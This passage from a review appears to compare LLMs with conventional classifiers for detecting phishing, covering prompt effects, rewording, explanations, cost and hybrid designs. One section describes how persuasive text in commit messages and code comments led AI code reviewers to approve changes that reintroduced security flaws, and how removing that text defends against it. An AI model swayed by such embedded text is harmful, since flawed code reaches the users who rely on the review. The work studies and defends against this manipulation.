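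A much larger experiment points the same way. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, gave 2,000 synthetic emails to 11 models under ten sets of instructions, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. The models acted as email assistants that had to follow or block the links. These are the averages for four of the instructions:

| Instructions | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
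|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of phishing with one set of instructions and 97% with another. Much of this difference resembles the effect of moving a detection threshold, because the instructions that missed less phishing also blocked far more legitimate mail.

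Litvak then tried a specific instruction to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. If 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, that still means about 40 false alarms for each phishing email caught.

According to the paper, narrow instructions of this kind can weaken models that already detect phishing well. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from an average of 94.6% under general instructions to 75.4% under narrow ones. However, under the general instructions it also blocked 81% of legitimate mail. With its best narrow instruction, it caught 90.9% of phishing and blocked 7.1% of legitimate mail, a large improvement overall.

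More seriously, the domain instruction fitted the test data too well. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the sender and link shared a domain, but real colleagues often send links to documents or meetings hosted elsewhere. On 100 extra legitimate emails with links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. The legitimate emails also contained no urgent language or requests for verification, so the test could not measure how often the models would block a genuine but urgent message.

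The domain instruction also made the models miss more of the phishing emails in which the sender and the link used the same domain. On the 73 emails of this kind, average recall was 43.1% with the domain instruction and 81.2% with minimal instructions. On the other phishing emails, it was 84.6% with the domain instruction and 54.9% with minimal instructions. A sentence in the instructions had therefore produced a shortcut much like those that other detectors learn from training data.

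Telling the models to look for other suspicious signs even when the domains matched restored much of the lost recall, but how much legitimate mail they blocked depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails rose from 30% to 77%, and it blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 96% recall but blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail. An operator who changes the model or the instructions therefore needs to retest the two together.

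### Accuracy on original and reworded messages

To measure the effect of rewording, Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails in professional language. All three of their models had caught the original emails. After the researchers removed failed rewrites, 189 remained. The table compares the share of these that each model missed with its false positive rate on 170 legitimate English emails from another of their tests.

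| Model | Reworded phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |

Grok-3 missed none of the rewrites but flagged almost a quarter of legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest false positives and missed the most rewrites. Differences in how readily the models flag any email could explain much of this ranking. When the researchers translated the legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude's average false positive rate rose to 24.1% and Grok's to 43.3%.

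Toth and colleagues tested newer models on each email and six rewrites of it, which varied its length and the organisations it named. Gemini 3.1 Pro was up to two percentage points more accurate on the rewrites than on the originals, while Qwen 2.5 72B was less accurate. These figures cover all three classes, so they don't isolate the effect on phishing.

The two models made opposite kinds of error. Gemini labelled 33 phishing emails valid but flagged 398 valid emails as phishing, or about 5% of valid emails if the three classes were equal in size. Qwen flagged 29 valid emails but labelled 1,190 phishing emails valid, or about 15% of phishing emails on the same assumption. Giving Gemini the sender, links and attachment names as well reduced its errors to 13 missed phishing emails and 215 false alarms. However, an LLM had made up much of this information to fill in missing details. Its rules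 gave phishing emails deceptive domains and allowed genuine ones for valid emails, which made the two easier to separate.

Conventional classifiers can also detect LLM-written phishing if their training data suit the mail they receive. *CyberCane* (2026) reports a test in which the legitimate mail came from the same source in training and testing, and only the phishing changed, from human-written to LLM-written. One simple trained classifier caught 92.6% of the LLM-written phishing and flagged 0.9% of legitimate mail. A method that only compared words with those in known phishing caught 27.2%, down from 44.0% on human-written phishing. The false alarm rate rose well above the intended 1% only when the legitimate mail came from a different source than in training.

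*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026), one of the most recent comparisons, tested three LLMs and Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a confidence value but no text. It is weaker evidence of how well the models read emails than its title suggests, because they received no message bodies, only details such as the sender, the subject, an urgency score and the number of spelling errors. The last two are among the least dependable signs of phishing, and the dataset supplied them already calculated. Nobody has documented how the dataset's labels were assigned. Jev had the best results, catching 98% of the phishing, but it also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails (38%).

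### Whether explanations and reasoning help

An LLM writes from left to right, so reasoning can affect its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. Thapa and colleagues asked for TRUE or FALSE followed by an explanation, but the DeepSeek models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model caught 76% of the spam, compared with 27% for the Qwen model of the same size. It also had a higher false positive rate (18% compared with 11%) and took seven times as long. Reasoning probably helped, but DeepSeek's additional training could account for some of the gain.

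Hasan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking models for step-by-step analysis. Compared with plain instructions, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4 but fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for GPT-4o and from 0.69 to 0.64 for Grok-3. This was a weak test of reasoning, because the step-by-step instructions told the models to do the analysis internally and return only a label.

Malik and colleagues conclude from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) that a convincing explanation is also poor evidence that a verdict is right. Even a correct verdict can have the wrong explanation. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six LLMs 247 code files with known security flaws and 250 corrected files. With neutral instructions, five of the models flagged over 95% of the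 flawed files. But when the researchers read the explanations, they found that 46% to 71% of those for correct verdicts, depending on the model, cited something other than the known flaw.

Those five models also flagged at least 88% of the corrected files. About a quarter of the false alarms that the researchers checked were real flaws of another kind, so the actual false positive rate is lower. Even so, recall above 95% is weak evidence that a model can detect flaws if it flags nearly every file.

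Explanations are more useful for showing why a detector fails. Litvak examined 281 of the longer answers in which the model had let same-domain phishing through, and 65% of them cited the matching domains. In some, the model had noted an odd web address but let the email through because the domains matched. An operator could read such answers and see which instruction to change.

### Text that sways the verdict

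Text in or around an item can also influence an LLM's verdict. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the text accompanying a code change could lead two widely used automated review tools to approve 32 of 33 changes that brought back known security flaws.

The most effective defence was to remove that text before the review. Removing only the description of the change restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Also removing the commit message (the author's note on the change) and the code comments restored it in 12 more. The tools had approved the remaining four changes even without persuasive text, so the text did not cause those misses.

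In *When AI Bias Becomes a Security Bug*, a summary for the RSA Conference, Zurkus reports that removing misleading metadata restored correct detection in nearly every case. The current version of the study supports this, with 28 of 32 cases restored. Some other figures in the summary differ from the paper's, probably because the researchers have since revised the paper.

Telling the model to ignore such text seems to work less well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a study in which separating code from unverifiable comments was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them. It also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models, so the size of the problem is still in dispute. In another study it reviews, surrounding text mainly changed how readily models flagged code, not how well they told flawed code from sound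 code, so a test of this weakness needs to include harmless items too.

Removing context can discard useful evidence. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) suggests that some cues, such as whether a change comes from a first-time contributor, could improve detection. Removing context is also harder with phishing, because the persuasive text is the email itself. Software could instead check facts, such as who owns the sender's domain, and give them to the model separately from the claims in the message.

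### Cost, speed and consistency

Thapa and colleagues report that conventional classifiers were about 1.38 million times faster than the LLMs, but the averages in their table give a ratio of more than 9 million. Neither figure is reliable, because the LLM times cover whole test runs, while the conventional times are for 1,000 emails and probably leave out the time spent turning text into features. The gap is certainly large, since logistic regression took a fraction of a second and the slowest LLM took almost six hours.

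Commercial LLMs run on faster computers. In Malik and colleagues' test, the three LLMs averaged 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per email, and Jev averaged 0.6. The LLMs cost roughly $30 to $100 per million emails, and Jev cost $15. Full messages would cost more, because these inputs were only a few hundred tokens long. Litvak left out the largest models as too slow and expensive for sorting email, so the affordable models may not perform as well as the best LLMs.

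An LLM may not answer in the required form, whereas a conventional classifier always returns a score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy dropped from 81% to 71% when unusable answers counted as errors, which implies that about one answer in eight was unusable. In Litvak's test, the share of usable answers ranged from 80% to almost 100% across models.

Rewording an email can also change a model's verdict. Toth and colleagues tested models on original emails and six rewrites of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all seven versions correctly for 61% of the originals, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so for 53%. Many of the failures were confusions between spam and valid mail, so the figures for phishing alone would be higher.

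### Combining the two

Thapa and colleagues propose using conventional classifiers for most emails and sending only the hardest to an LLM. Malik and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Jev as the first stage. Neither group tested its proposal.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 emails are phishing. A cheap engine with a low threshold passes 98 of them to the LLM, along with 5% of the legitimate emails (4,995). The LLM catches 95% of the phishing it receives and wrongly flags 4% of the legitimate mail. Together they catch 93 phishing emails and raise about 200 false alarms. The LLM alone would catch 95 but raise almost 4,000 false alarms, and it would have to process about 20 times as many emails. (This assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. If both find the same legitimate emails suspicious, there will be more false alarms.)

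However, the LLM can't catch phishing emails that the first engine doesn't send it. If attackers reword their emails so that the first engine sends the LLM only 60 of the 100, the pair will catch at most 60, however well the LLM handles rewording. An operator who adds an LLM because the old engine misses reworded phishing therefore needs to send it some of the mail that the old engine labels safe. Litvak suggests having a second model recheck emails that the first labels safe, but has not tested this either. It would cost far more, because almost all mail is legitimate and the second model would have to process it too.

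Sending only uncertain cases to the LLM requires confidence values that mean something. Malik and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted emails into ten groups by the stated probability of phishing, and compared each group's average probability with the share that really was phishing:

calibration error = the sum, over the groups, of (share of emails in the group) × |actual phishing rate − average stated probability|

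The two best models, one of which was Jev, gave probabilities that were off by an average of about 16 percentage points. With errors that large, Jev could classify many emails itself that it should have escalated.

Another way to combine the two is to have a language model read the message and conventional software check the facts. PiMRef, the identity checker described earlier, uses models to pick out the claimed sender and the request, and a database to supply the official domains. Litvak's results support dividing the work this way. Even with instructions that warned about matching domains, three models each let through 7 to 9 of the 10 hardest phishing emails on a repeat test, partly because they guessed from a domain's name whether it was well established. Software could look up when the domain was registered and give the model that date.
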